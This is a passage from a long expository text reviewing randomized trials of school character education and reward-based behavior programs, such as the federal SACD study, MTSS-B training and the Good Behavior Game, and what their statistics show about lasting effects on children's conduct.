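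Leo might keep waiting his turn after the rewards stop because waiting has become automatic, because he has become better at holding on to a thought, because he enjoys it when classmates listen to him, or because he now thinks other children deserve to finish speaking. His teacher might get a clue if a classmate's sleeve drifted toward a candle during a science lesson. If Leo waits only from routine, he might put his hand up, but if he waits because he cares about his classmates, he would shout.

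## Two federal trials of school programs in the United States

By the early 2000s, fourteen American states required schools to teach character and another fourteen encouraged it. Burghardt, Kalb and colleagues (2006) noted in *Social and Character Development Research Program National Evaluation* that few researchers had tested the programs rigorously. This paper was the plan for a federal trial that compared seven character programs with whatever schools were already doing, and the results came out in 2010. A second federal trial, published in 2022, tested a schoolwide system of praise and points.

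The experiments with tokens and prizes had shown that rewards can change the behavior of selected pupils, at least for a while. These two trials tested whether a program can improve the behavior of everyone in an ordinary school. Most schools would want to know that before they worry about what happens when the program ends.

### Seven programs in 84 schools

For the first trial, the Institute of Education Sciences and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded seven research teams, each with its own program. Each team recruited between 10 and 18 elementary schools, paired similar ones, and randomly chose one school in each pair to get the program. Sparks (2010) reports in *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* that the trial covered 84 schools in six states and more than 6,000 pupils, whom researchers followed from the start of third grade to the end of fifth.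 A contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, analyzed the results from all seven sites.

| Program | Research team | What it mainly involved |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and Behavioral Competencies | University at Buffalo | Discipline rules, social skills training, peer tutoring and mediation, parent training |
| Competence Support Program | University of North Carolina | Lessons in solving social problems, and help for teachers in managing relationships in class |
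| Love in a Big World | Vanderbilt University | Reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty, plus assemblies and service projects |
| PATHS (Promoting Alternative Thinking Strategies) | Children's Institute | Lessons on emotions, self-control and getting along |
| Positive Action | Oregon State University | Short lessons on self-concept, honesty and treating others well, plus schoolwide activities |
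| 4Rs (Reading, Writing, Respect, and Resolution) | New York University | Stories and writing that lead into lessons on resolving conflict |
| Second Step | University of Maryland | Lessons on empathy, managing emotions and solving problems |

Six of the seven programs mainly taught lessons. The seventh, Academic and Behavioral Competencies, was the closest to behavior management. The Institute of Education Sciences describes it as including special methods for children with conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. William Pelham, who led the team, was known for treating these children with praise, points and daily report cards, so the program probably relied on rewards more than the others did. But each school received a complete program, so the trial could not show whether rewards added anything to the lessons.

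Pupils spent about 50 minutes at a time filling in questionnaires. Teachers rated each pupil, and parents and principals also answered questions. The evaluators used these responses to construct 20 outcomes covering social and emotional competence, behavior, academic performance and school atmosphere. The outcomes included altruism, empathy and aggression, but unlike Hartshorne and May in the 1920s, the evaluators did not give pupils a chance to secretly cheat or keep a gift for themselves.

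### Sixteen significant results out of 420

The evaluators estimated the effect on each of the 20 outcomes in each of three years, which produced 60 estimates for the seven programs combined and 420 for the programs individually. They also estimated whether pupils in program schools improved faster over the three years, which added 126 estimates for individual programs. If none of the programs had any effect, about 5 percent of these estimates would still be statistically significant. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) reports how many were.

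| Estimates | Total | Significant results expected by chance | Significant results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs combined, year by year | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Each program, year by year | 420 | 21 | 16 |
| Each program, growth over three years | 126 | About 6 | 6 |

Of the 16 significant results for individual programs, 9 were beneficial and 7 were harmful. Of the 6 for growth, 2 were beneficial and 4 were harmful. The growth analysis of all seven programs combined produced no significant results. These findings are roughly what we would expect if none of the seven programs had any effect.

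The comparison with chance is only a guide, because the outcomes are related. A pupil who hits classmates will probably score badly for aggression, classroom disruption and minor delinquency, and again the next year. If one comparison school happens to have an unusually rough third grade, several estimates will favor the program at once. Related outcomes do not change the expected number of false alarms, but they make the actual number vary more. In the extreme case, 60 copies of the same questionnaire would give either 60 false alarms or none, though the average over many trials would still be 3. Two significant results out of 60 are therefore consistent with the programs having no effect, but eight would be too. A formal test would have to account for how closely the outcomes were related.

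In planning the trial, Burghardt and colleagues calculated that it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations across all seven programs. On the planners' assumptions, if the programs had truly improved every outcome by that much, about 42 of the 60 combined estimates should have been significant by the usual standard. A true improvement of 0.10 should have produced about 20 significant estimates, and one of 0.05 about 7. The trial is therefore good evidence against a general improvement of 0.10 or more, but it could easily have missed one of 0.05. The planners used expected figures, and the actual precision probably differed somewhat from outcome to outcome.

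The trial was much less informative about any single program. The planners put the smallest detectable effect for two sites at 0.29, and the same arithmetic gives about 0.4 for one site. Few school programs have effects that large. Combining the programs does not solve this problem, because averaging can hide the effect of a good one. If one program had raised altruism by 0.3 and the other six had done nothing, the average effect would have been 0.04, far too small for the trial to detect.

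Heiser (2010), in *Study questions effectiveness of character education*, told New York school board members that the programs "had no effect" on pupils' behavior. Ruby and Doolittle wrote instead that there was no evidence of improvement. Their description is safer because the trial could have detected only a fairly large effect of each program.

After the first year of Love in a Big World, pupils in its schools scored higher on altruism than pupils in the comparison schools. By the third year that gain was gone, and the program's pupils were less engaged with learning, felt less safe and had a less positive attitude to school. It would be rash to conclude that the program made children kinder at first or harmed them later, because about three false alarms are to be expected among the 60 estimates for each program, and the early gain in altruism may have been one of them.

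The evaluators also looked for effects among particular groups of pupils, and here they found more significant results than expected by chance. They found 8 out of 54 when they divided pupils by gender, against 2 or 3 expected, and 41 out of 270 when they divided them by how many problems they had at the start, against 13 or 14 expected. Some of the excess could be because the outcomes were related, but 41 is a lot, which suggests that the programs affected some pupils differently from others. The results do not show that the pupils with the most problems benefited, because harmful effects also count as significant. Ruby and Doolittle concluded that the programs had not improved outcomes for specific subgroups.

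### What the comparison schools were doing

Supporters of character education raised several objections to the trial. The most important concerns the treatment contrast, or the difference between what program schools and comparison schools did. Over the three years, 20 to 36 percent of teachers in the comparison schools reported activities aimed at a character education goal, compared with 68 to 72 percent in the program schools.

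Suppose, for example, that character activities improve behavior by 0.2 standard deviations in the classes of teachers who use them and have no effect in other classes. If 70 percent of teachers use them in program schools and 28 percent in comparison schools, the average difference between the schools will be 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.28), or about 0.08. The trial would usually have failed to detect a difference that small, even though the activities worked.

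The evaluators had anticipated the problem and planned to record what the comparison schools offered, because the trial measured what a program adds to ordinary practice. According to NSF's *Social and Character Development Study (SACD)*, a catalog entry for the trial's data, the teams generally looked for schools that had no established schoolwide program. The contrast between program and comparison schools was therefore about as large as a school could expect when first adopting a program. The percentages may also understate this contrast because they count teachers, not hours. A teacher who led one discussion about honesty and a teacher who taught Positive Action four days a week could both have reported a character activity.

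This reply is enough for a principal, whose own school will also be doing some character education already. But it does not settle whether teaching can improve character, because a trial that compares more lessons with fewer cannot show what would happen to children who had none, and few such children exist.

The programs also changed classrooms more than schools. They did not increase schoolwide strategies for social development or affect teachers' own habits, such as modeling polite behavior or involving pupils in decisions. Linda McKay, a former adviser to the Education Department on character grants, took the results as support for her view that character education has to involve the whole school, including staff and parents. She may be right, but the trial is weak evidence for her view. The designers had intended several of the programs to change the whole school, and the trial showed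 that this is difficult without showing that it would have worked.

Random assignment can make it harder still, because it gives programs to principals and teachers who may have little interest in them. If lack of commitment explained the results, the schools that carried out their programs well should have done better than the rest, but Sparks reports that they did not. That comparison was not randomized, so the schools that carried out their programs well may have differed in other ways. Still, well-run schools usually start with an advantage, so it is surprising that they did no better.

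### Whether three years was long enough

Brian Flay, who led the Positive Action team, argued that in poor urban neighborhoods "it takes a while for the effects to become significant". Joseph Mazzola, director of the Character Education Partnership, thought that lasting results would take three years or more.

If effects build up slowly, pupils in program schools should at least have been pulling ahead of the others by fifth grade. In the growth analysis, this pattern appeared no more often than chance would produce. A better version of Flay's argument is that the pupils were already in third grade when the programs began. A school that keeps a program for many years will have pupils who started it in kindergarten, but the trial had none.

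Flay and Mark Greenberg, who has studied PATHS, raised a different objection, that most pupils had little room to improve. Greenberg said that effects are harder to see if 80 percent of pupils have no behavior problems. Allen Ruby answered that the research teams had agreed to the sample and design in advance and had thought their programs would help everyone. He asked why a program should be given to the entire school if only a troubled minority can benefit.

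Ruby had the stronger argument, judged by the programs' own claims. The programs were supposed to benefit all children, and a child who never hits anyone can still become more generous or more honest. But Greenberg was right about the measures, because a questionnaire about aggression cannot show improvement in a child who already has the best possible score.

Another weakness, which received less attention, was that only about 65 percent of parents initially agreed to let their children take part, and at one site only 53 percent did. Researchers also stopped following pupils who changed schools. The results therefore describe children with cooperative parents and fairly settled homes. If the programs mainly help children who have neither, the trial would have missed some of the benefit.

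### Positive Action and 4Rs in their own teams' hands

Several of the seven teams published separate analyses of their own sites, with more encouraging results. These teams chose their own outcomes and statistical methods, and some used a longer follow-up.

The University of North Carolina team reported on 841 children in ten rural schools. Fraser and Guo (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Social and Character Development Programs in Elementary Schools*, found that by fifth grade the program had improved pupils' concentration and helpfulness and reduced relational aggression, such as excluding others or spreading rumors. The effect sizes were between 0.2 and 0.3. Because there were only ten schools, chance had left the two groups noticeably different in race, income and family structure before the program began. Fraser and Guo adjusted for this statistically, so the result depends partly on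 whether they adjusted for the right variables.

In 2011 the New York University team reported two-year results for the 4Rs program from 1,184 children in 18 New York City schools. Pupils in program schools were less likely to assume that others meant them harm and less likely to choose aggressive solutions to imaginary conflicts. Their teachers rated them as less aggressive and more socially skilled. Pupils who had started with the most behavior problems also gained in reading and math. The first two results measure what the lessons taught, so pupils could have produced them just by learning the answers taught in the lessons. The teachers' ratings are a closer measure of conduct, but, as in Weber County, the teachers who rated pupils in program schools also taught the program.

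The Positive Action team went further than the others, continuing in its Chicago schools until pupils reached eighth grade. In 2010, according to Sparks, Flay expected to publish findings of lower rates of bullying and substance abuse among pupils who had stayed in the program. That comparison needs care, because pupils who stay in one school for years tend to have more stable lives than pupils who keep moving.

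In *Using Social-Emotional and Character Development to Improve Academic Outcomes*, Bavarian, Lewis and colleagues (2013) compared all the pupils, including those who joined late, in seven program schools and seven similar schools. Teachers' ratings of academic motivation rose in the program schools and gradually fell in the others. The program schools also did better on absenteeism. The effect on math scores for all pupils was only borderline, and gains in test scores were clearer in particular groups, such as African American boys in reading.

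These results partly answer Flay's complaint about time, but they have weaknesses that were unavoidable in a longer trial. Of the 624 third-graders who began the study, 131 were still there in eighth grade. Most of the eighth-graders had therefore received only part of the program, and families' moves had determined who remained in each school. For outcomes taken from school records, the researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect improvement but not harm. An improvement that would arise by chance 8 percent of the time under the usual test is counted as 4 percent under a one-tailed test, which makes it significant. Bavarian and colleagues explained that they used these tests because they had few schools and had predicted improvement, and they checked their findings against a stricter test. But four of the six significant growth results in the federal analysis were harmful, which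 is a good reason not to rule out harm in advance.

Flay, who co-wrote the Chicago study, is married to Carol Allred, the founder of Positive Action. He was open about his involvement, and researchers who believe in a program may run it better. But they also make many choices about which outcomes to publish and how to analyze them, and the result they hope for could influence those choices. The federal evaluation reported all its estimates together, so readers can see that 16 of 420 were significant. That count isn't possible when results are spread across separate articles, each on a different set of outcomes.

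An earlier trial in 20 Hawaiian schools, also run by Flay's group, provides some further support for Positive Action. Pupils in the program were less likely to report substance use, violence or sexual activity, and their schools had less absenteeism. *Effects of a Social-Emotional and Character Development (SECD) program, Positive Action* (2023) calls outcomes of this kind "distal manifestations of character". They are far removed from character itself, since a pupil may attend school more because lessons have become more pleasant, and may avoid drugs out of fear of the consequences.

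PATHS has had a longer test outside the United States, in a Zurich trial that followed pupils into adulthood.

### Praise and points in 89 schools

The 2022 trial tested rewarded conduct more directly. It studied training in multi-tiered systems of support for behavior (MTSS-B), a broader name for the schoolwide approach usually called positive behavioral interventions and supports. By 2018 more than 25,000 American schools said they were using the approach. Condliffe, Zhu and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 58 elementary schools to receive the training and 31 to carry on as usual, as reported in *Study of Training in Multi-Tiered Systems of Support for Behavior*. The schools were in nine districts across six states and had more low-income pupils than the national average.

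Each participating school chose three to five rules, such as "be safe" and "be respectful". Teachers explained what the rules meant in the classroom, hallway and cafeteria, and had pupils practice. They then praised pupils who followed the rules, naming what each had done. One of the study's examples, "That's great that you waited your turn to speak!", praises the same behavior that the hand-raising card rewards. Schools learned to set up systems of tickets or points that pupils could exchange for extra recess or free reading time. Condliffe and colleagues also list a game in which the whole class earned a reward together.

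In the second year, schools added a program called Check In Check Out for pupils who were still misbehaving. Each pupil met an adult every morning to set goals, carried a card on which teachers rated the pupil's behavior during the day, and reviewed it with the adult in the afternoon. The trainers encouraged schools to reward pupils for handing in the card and for reaching a daily points target.

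By the second year, about four-fifths of the schools that received the training were fully carrying out the schoolwide practices, compared with about a quarter of the others. The difference was clear, but the comparison schools also used many of the same practices to some extent. The trial therefore tested more systematic praise and rewards against less systematic use, rather than against none.

Teachers rated the behavior of about 25,000 pupils each year on a scale from 0 (never occurred) to 5 (almost always occurred). Disruptive behavior averaged about 0.6 in both groups of schools. The difference between them was 0.03 points or less in each year and was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in helpful behavior toward other pupils, attention to schoolwork, emotional outbursts or withdrawal. Reading and math scores were the same.

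This null result is stronger evidence than the one from the character programs. It comes from a trial of one program in 89 schools, whereas the character trial tested seven programs in a dozen schools each. The study's organizers also had no reason to want the program to fail. An expert panel had chosen the trainers for their record, and the research team included Catherine Bradshaw, whose own trials had found benefits from schoolwide positive behavior support. The teachers who rated the pupils knew whether their school had the program, which would normally bias the ratings in its favor. But training in behavior could also have made them quicker to notice misbehavior, which would bias the ratings against it.

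Classroom observers did count 22 percent fewer disruptions in participating schools, an average of 6.96 per 15 minutes compared with 8.88 in the others. Teachers in the participating schools also managed changes of activity more smoothly, anticipated pupils' needs better and watched the class more closely. Their pupils were more engaged and cooperative.

Classrooms were calmer, but teachers did not report better behavior among the pupils in them. Condliffe and colleagues point out that the two measures cover different things. An observer records how one class runs during a short visit, while a teacher judges how each pupil behaves over a longer period and in many kinds of lesson. A well-organized teacher leaves pupils fewer idle moments in which to misbehave, but the same pupils may behave as they always did when another adult is in charge. On that reading, the program improved the situation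 more than it improved the children, which is consistent with Hartshorne and May's findings. But observers visited only at the end of the second year, so there are no earlier observations for comparison, and the visits can't show how pupils behaved elsewhere.

### The most disruptive pupils

Before the program began, the researchers decided to look separately at the 15 percent of pupils whom teachers rated as most disruptive. These pupils did benefit. Their disruptive behavior scores averaged 1.64 in participating schools and 1.69 in the others at the end of the first year, and 1.17 and 1.25 at the end of the second. Both differences were statistically significant.

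These effects are small on a five-point scale. Put more generously, the first means that the program prevented about a third of the usual increase in disruptive behavior between fall and spring. The gain is also too small to show up in the whole school's average. If 15 percent of pupils improve by 0.08 and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only 0.012.

This finding is more believable than the earlier trial's subgroup results because the researchers had named the group in advance and had reason from earlier studies to expect an effect there. The benefit appeared again when they defined the group by visits to the principal's office instead of teachers' ratings. It was larger, especially in the second year, when they narrowed the group to the pupils with the worst behavior. But the finding relies on ratings from teachers who were also giving out the praise and points, and a little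 bias could produce a difference of 0.08.

These pupils also improved a great deal without the program. Between the end of the first year and the end of the second, their average rating fell by 0.47 points in the participating schools and by 0.44 in the others. New teachers were rating the pupils by then, some pupils had moved away, and children who behave unusually badly one fall often behave more normally later.

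The individual rewards probably contributed little. The benefit had already appeared in the first year, before any school had started Check In Check Out, and it was not significantly larger in the second. Only 19 percent of the most disruptive pupils in participating schools received this kind of extra help, partly because schools chose pupils for it differently than the researchers did. The benefit seems to have come from the ordinary schoolwide package of clear rules, better-organized lessons, praise and points, but the trial cannot separate the effects of these parts. It offers some support for the idea that rewards are most useful to children who are not already behaving well, a group that the laboratory experiments on helping and sharing had mostly left out.

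### Why earlier trials found more

Earlier randomized trials had made schoolwide positive behavior support look more effective. One, reported by Bradshaw and colleagues in 2012, included more than 12,000 children in 37 Maryland elementary schools. In schools with the program, teachers rated pupils as more helpful to others and as having fewer behavior and concentration problems, and pupils were about a third less likely to be sent to the office. In a trial in Hawaii and Illinois, people in schools with a similar program saw their schools as safer. The 2022 trial tested for this effect but did not find it.

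Condliffe and colleagues' main explanation is that their schools had less misbehavior to correct. District leaders had volunteered schools they believed had serious problems, but teachers' ratings showed otherwise. Even the most disruptive 15 percent of pupils behaved about as well as, or better than, the average pupil in the earlier published trials. This fits the finding that the program helped the worst-behaved pupils most. If the explanation is right, thousands of schools are running an elaborate reward system for pupils who don't need one.

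There are other possible reasons. Visits to the office may fall partly because the program trains teachers to handle minor misbehavior in class. The 2022 trial also left out some features of the full approach. District staff gave limited support, and the researchers could not spend time winning over teachers beforehand because nobody yet knew which schools would get the program. Later, about two-fifths of the principals and team leaders interviewed said some staff did not share the program's philosophy. Teachers who think children should not earn points for ordinary politeness may award them half-heartedly. Comparison schools had probably also changed since the earlier trials, as praise and posted rules became normal practice in American schools.

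Most of these explanations could be true together. Pooled averages across many studies are more favorable than the 2022 result, but they combine studies with strong and weak designs. The 2022 trial is the better guide for a school with fairly orderly pupils, though the earlier trials may still be more useful for a school with serious disorder.

### The year after the training

In the follow-up year of the 2022 trial, after the trainers had left, the researchers collected only pupils' test scores, not new teacher ratings of behavior. The effect on behavior in that year is therefore unknown, even for the disruptive pupils who had improved.

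During the program, the most disruptive pupils in participating schools were about 0.11 standard deviations ahead of their counterparts in reading, which Condliffe and colleagues equate to 2.4 months of learning. They write that this effect "was not sustained in the year afterward". The pupils were still 0.09 ahead that year, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, in a smaller sample from fewer schools. The trial was too small to tell whether the gain lasted. Even a lasting gain in reading would not show that the better behavior had lasted.

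Even behavior ratings from the follow-up year would not have shown whether good conduct lasts after rewards stop, because most pupils were presumably still receiving praise and points. Although the training had ended, about three-quarters of the participating schools were still fully carrying out the schoolwide practices in the spring of that year. That is a success for the trainers, because schools often drop a program when outside help stops.

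The fifth-graders would move on to middle schools that gave no points for waiting to speak. Researchers could then ask their new teachers, who did not know which elementary school each child came from, whether the children from participating schools still waited.

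## School programs whose pupils were followed for years afterward

The best-known evidence that rewarding young children can do lasting good comes from the Good Behavior Game, a classroom contest that first-graders in Baltimore played in the mid-1980s. As young adults, they had fewer drug problems and somewhat less antisocial behavior than schoolmates from other classes. Researchers who tested the game in 77 schools in England found little or no benefit.

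Neither of the two federal trials measured pupils' conduct after a program had ended. Other research teams have followed pupils for much longer, in one case until they were 39. Several found that early help changed how the pupils' lives turned out. It is much harder to tell whether rewards caused those changes, or whether anyone came to care about good conduct for its own sake.

### How the game works

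Barrish, Saunders and Wolf introduced the Good Behavior Game in 1969. Kellam, Brown and colleagues (2007) describe the Baltimore version in *Effects of a Universal Classroom Behavior Management Program*. The teacher posted a few rules and split the class into three teams, dividing the boys, girls, disruptive children and shy children equally among them. Classes usually played while pupils worked on their own and the teacher was busy with a small group. Each time a child broke a rule, it counted against their team. Any team with four or fewer broken rules at the end won a reward, so all three could win.

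At first, classes played three times a week for ten minutes. The teacher announced each game and gave out the rewards as soon as it ended. Every three weeks or so, the games became about ten minutes longer, up to a limit of three hours. Later, the teacher started games without telling the class and held back the rewards until the end of the day or week. Pupils couldn't tell whether a game was on, so they had to behave as if it was. Stokes and Baer had recommended making rewards hard to predict.

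*Understanding Mechanisms of Change in the Development of Antisocial Behavior* (van Lier, Vuijk and Crijnen, 2005) studied an extended Dutch version of the game. Teachers first gave stickers after each game, then rewards at the end of the week, and later at the end of the month. In the last phase, they explained that the rules also applied when nobody was playing, and complimented pupils who followed them.

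Besides offering prizes, the game makes the rules clear, puts disruptive children on teams with calmer ones, and gives every child teammates who may lose out if he misbehaves. Even a large and lasting benefit would therefore not prove that the prizes caused it.

### Baltimore's first-graders at 19 to 21

The Baltimore trial began in the 1985–86 school year in 19 elementary schools. Researchers randomly chose six schools to try the game, then randomly chose which first-grade classes in those schools would play. Eight classes with 238 children played, and six classes with 169 children in the same schools did not. The schools had spread pupils evenly across classes beforehand. Another 515 pupils, from schools that tested a reading program or taught as usual, formed a second comparison group. Teachers of the game received 40 hours of training and then regular support, and the children played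 for two years.

When the children were 19 to 21, interviewers questioned them by telephone without knowing which class each child had been in. They reached 77 percent of those who had played and 75 percent of the comparison group from the same schools. These are good figures after so long, although interviewers reached fewer men than women.

The table shows the results before any statistical adjustment. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the game had no effect.

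| Outcome | Played the game | Same-school comparison | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial personality disorder, everyone | 17% | 25% | 7% |
| Antisocial personality disorder, most aggressive boys | 38% | 80% | 10% |
| Drug abuse or dependence, men | 19% | 38% | 1% |
| Alcohol abuse or dependence, everyone | 13% | 20% | 8% |
| Smoking ten or more cigarettes a day, men | 6% | 19% | 3% |
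| Finished high school, everyone | 72% | 64% | 16% |

Antisocial personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who persistently disregard the rights of others, for example by lying, fighting or breaking the law without remorse. Of all these outcomes, it is the closest to what character educators hope to prevent. The difference of 8 percentage points would matter a great deal if the game caused it, but it was not quite statistically significant. In analyses that allowed for the small number of schools, a difference this large would occur by chance about 13 or 14 percent of the time if the game had no effect.

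People often quote a more dramatic result. The American Institutes for Research's one-page summary, *Long Term Benefits of the Good Behavior Game*, reports the disorder in 41 percent of the most aggressive boys who played the game and 86 percent of those in ordinary classes. It gives no group sizes. Both percentages come from a statistical model, and interviewers recorded rates of 38 and 80 percent.

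Both pairs of figures come from very few boys. The published percentages and probabilities fit a group of about 16 aggressive boys who had played the game, 6 of whom developed the disorder, and only 5 who had not played it, 4 of whom developed the disorder. If two of those four had not developed it, the rates would have been almost identical. The model's estimate is more precise because it also uses results from less aggressive children, and the difference was significant in that model. But its estimate for the most aggressive boys depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted to everyone else.

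The finding on drugs is firmer. Men who had played the game were half as likely as men who had not to have abused or become dependent on illegal drugs, and the difference remained significant under all three statistical methods. Women's rates were about the same in both groups, at 8 and 7 percent. Kellam and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so some of the favorable results may be due to chance.

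The same first-grade teachers also played the game with the following year's pupils, but received little further training or support. Among the men in this second group, 19 percent of those who had played had drug problems, compared with 32 percent of the same-school comparison group. The benefit was greatest among boys who had been less aggressive in first grade, whereas in the original group it had been greatest among the most aggressive. The game had no significant effect on antisocial personality disorder, alcohol problems, smoking or graduation.

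Kellam and colleagues suspect that the teachers ran the game less carefully once they had less support. The game also did less to reduce these pupils' aggression at the time, which supports this explanation. But the researchers had not measured how well teachers ran the game in either year, so they could not test it. Chance is at least as plausible, because the original groups were so small.

### Seventy-seven English schools

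The English trial was much larger. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Good Behaviour Game* (2018), 38 primary schools played the game from September 2015 to July 2017 while 39 carried on as usual. The 3,084 pupils were 6 or 7 years old when researchers first assessed them. Teachers rated their behavior every year during the two years of play and for two years afterward.

In the trial's final report, *The Good Behaviour Game intervention to improve behavioural and other outcomes*, Humphrey, Hennessey and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that the game had improved any outcome, and they did not recommend it. The trial was large enough to detect a useful effect. *Game over?*, another paper on its results, puts the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect at 0.16 standard deviations.

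A different analysis of the same pupils was more favorable. Troncoso and Humphrey (2021), in *Playing the long game*, modeled how each child's ratings changed over the whole period instead of comparing the groups at one point. They found that concentration problems declined faster in the schools that had played the game. By the last year, when the pupils were 10 or 11, the difference was about 0.08 standard deviations, which few teachers would notice. The game had no reliable effect on disruptive behavior, its main target.

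Troncoso and Humphrey also looked at the 485 pupils who started with raised levels of conduct problems. Teachers rated these pupils' helpful and cooperative behavior 0.38 standard deviations higher in schools that played the game. This result cannot show that the game caused the difference, because the model assumed the same difference in all five years of ratings, including those made before anyone had played.

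Other results for at-risk pupils conflict. The Education Endowment Foundation reported tentative signs that boys at risk of conduct problems became a little less disruptive and concentrated better. Troncoso and Humphrey found no reliable difference for such boys on any of their three ratings, and Humphrey and colleagues found that at-risk boys in schools with the game reported more bullying. Because these analyses of the same trial disagree so much, none of their findings about at-risk boys deserves much confidence.

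### Why England did not repeat Baltimore

English classes may have played the game too little. Over two years they averaged 1,066 minutes, or just under 18 hours, in sessions of about 15 minutes. A Baltimore class that followed the official schedule for 27 weeks of first grade would have played for nearly 70 hours, and then more in second grade. Nobody recorded whether the Baltimore teachers kept to the schedule.

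The Education Endowment Foundation reported that English classes that followed the program closely did no better than the rest. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because teachers decided for themselves how much to play. The classes that played most may have differed in other ways, and probably none came close to 70 hours. The English trial shows that a light version of the game does little on average, but it doesn't show what a heavy version would do.

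Schools dropping out can explain less, because it could have hidden only a small benefit. Nine of the 38 schools stopped playing the game before the two years were up, and the researchers rightly kept them in the analysis. If the game had improved behavior by 0.25 standard deviations in the other 29 schools and done nothing in those nine, the average effect would still have been 0.19, which the trial had a good chance of detecting.

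Teachers in England were already using many of the game's methods. In the comparison schools, 95 percent had class rules, 60 percent gave prizes for good behavior at least weekly, and 67 percent rewarded groups that often. Kellam and colleagues estimated that up to half of the teachers in their Baltimore research were not prepared to manage a first-grade class. The game may have given teachers in 1985 methods they lacked, while teachers in England thirty years later already had them. *Game over?* checked whether the results depended on how far the game differed from teachers' usual practice, and found no sign that they did. That counts against the explanation, but a comparison within one trial can miss such an effect, especially if few schools were doing without rules and rewards.

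The English children may also have had less room to improve. Their disruptive behavior averaged between 1.6 and 1.7 at the start, on a scale from 1 to 6. Kellam's first-graders averaged about 2 on an older version of the scale, but the comparison is rough because the questions differed. Low risk could explain why the average English pupil did not benefit, but not why disruptive behavior did not clearly improve among the 485 pupils who did have problems. That group was far larger than the 21 or so aggressive boys on whom Baltimore's most quoted figures are based.

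The English follow-up may also have ended too early. Drug abuse and crime mostly begin after age 11, so a benefit could still appear. But the Baltimore children had already become less aggressive by the end of first grade. If the later benefits grew out of that early improvement, there is little reason to expect them in English pupils who hardly improved.

Together, the two trials make it fairly likely that playing the game intensively helped some Baltimore boys avoid drug problems. The evidence that the game halved antisocial personality disorder among the most aggressive boys is much weaker, because it comes from so few boys and the second group's results did not confirm it.

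*Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program* (Djamnezhad, Bergström and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Swedish pupils also behave better where the program's game isn't being played. The trial compared 43 classrooms in five schools over a school year. The estimates pointed toward better behavior in class but were very imprecise because there were so few schools. The program had no effect on conduct in the schools' common areas, even though its final phase was supposed to help good behavior spread.

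### Ten years of help for children already in trouble

Fast Track, an American program, gave its pupils far more help than the game did, and for far longer. Between 1991 and 1993, researchers screened 9,594 kindergartners at 55 schools and identified 979 with early conduct problems. Dodge, Bierman and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of early intervention on psychopathology, crime, and well-being at age 25*, report that 891 of them took part. The researchers randomly assigned clusters of schools to either the ten-year program or a comparison group.

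Children in the program received social skills training, coaching with peers, tutoring in reading, and classroom lessons on emotions and getting along. Parents learned to manage their children's behavior, and staff visited families at home. Almost all the children took part in first grade, and 80 percent still did in tenth.

At age 25, about nine years after the program ended, 59 percent of its former pupils had at least one psychiatric or substance abuse problem, compared with 69 percent of the comparison group. Interviewers did not know who had been in the program, and they also questioned a peer who knew the person well. The count includes anxiety and depression, so a lower figure does not by itself mean better character. But court records showed that the former pupils' convictions were also less serious, by 0.37 standard deviations for violent crime and 0.43 for drug crime.

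These results are more convincing than Baltimore's. The groups were much larger, and Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern at all four sites and in all three yearly intakes of children, whereas Baltimore's results varied from one intake to the next.

Fast Track's results provide almost no evidence about rewards, because no group received the rewards without the rest of the program. Training in behavior management commonly teaches parents to praise and reward good conduct, but it also teaches them to set limits and stay calm. The children were also learning to read better and make friends. Any of these could have kept a teenager out of court.

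In the mid-1980s, Richard Tremblay and colleagues in Montreal began working with boys from poor neighborhoods whose kindergarten teachers had found them disruptive. They randomly assigned some of about 250 boys to a two-year program that began when the boys were 7. In small groups at school, the boys practiced social skills and self-control alongside better-behaved classmates. At home, their parents learned to supervise them, reward good behavior, and punish bad behavior consistently but not harshly.

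Yann Algan and colleagues (2022) used official records to trace the boys to age 39, one of the longest follow-ups of any childhood program. Although the program lasted only two years, those who had been in it committed less crime as young adults and later earned about 20 percent more from employment than the comparison group. But rewards were only one of several things the parents learned to use, and the boys received training of their own, so these results can't be credited to rewards alone.

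### A better path without a better motive

Suppose a boy named Owen starts first grade by shoving children who get in his way, then stops because a team game gives him a reason to. His teacher sends him out of the room less often, so he hears more of the reading lessons. Calmer classmates let him join in at recess, and by the time he is 12 his friends are children who do their homework rather than steal. At 20 he has no criminal record, though he may care no more about other people's feelings than he did at six.

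An example with invented figures shows how large this effect could be. In it, 50 percent of boys with delinquent friends are later arrested, compared with 10 percent of other boys. If 40 percent of boys have delinquent friends, 26 percent of all boys will be arrested (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10). A program that cuts the share with delinquent friends to 20 percent reduces arrests to 18 percent, even if it doesn't change the boys' values. That eight-percentage-point drop is about the size of the difference in antisocial personality disorder in Baltimore.

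In *Behavior Game Played in Primary Grades Reduces Later Drug-Related Problems* (2010), an article from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, Kellam suggests that the game steers 5- and 6-year-olds away from the aggressive behavior that often leads to later trouble. He and his colleagues also thought that children who master the demands of first grade take a sense of competence into later grades. Both effects could occur without children valuing good conduct for its own sake.

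The Dutch trial offers some direct evidence for the role of friends. Van Lier and colleagues followed 664 children in 13 schools from age 7 to age 10, including a year after the game had ended. Every year the children named the classmates who started fights or said mean things, and those they liked most and least. Among the children with the worst records of antisocial behavior, those who had played the game improved considerably. As they improved, they made better-behaved friends and fewer classmates rejected them.

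Van Lier and colleagues also found that the well-behaved children started these friendships. The game may have encouraged this by putting well-behaved and disruptive children on the same team. The disruptive children may therefore have improved partly because their classmates were willing to befriend them.

A program in Montreal had similar results. Boys in that program were less likely to develop conduct disorder by 13, partly because they had spent the years from 10 to 12 with less delinquent friends. Closer supervision by parents also helped explain why they committed fewer offenses. Researchers had not assigned friends or supervision at random, so boys who were improving for other reasons may have attracted better friends. Still, two programs on different continents produced the same pattern.

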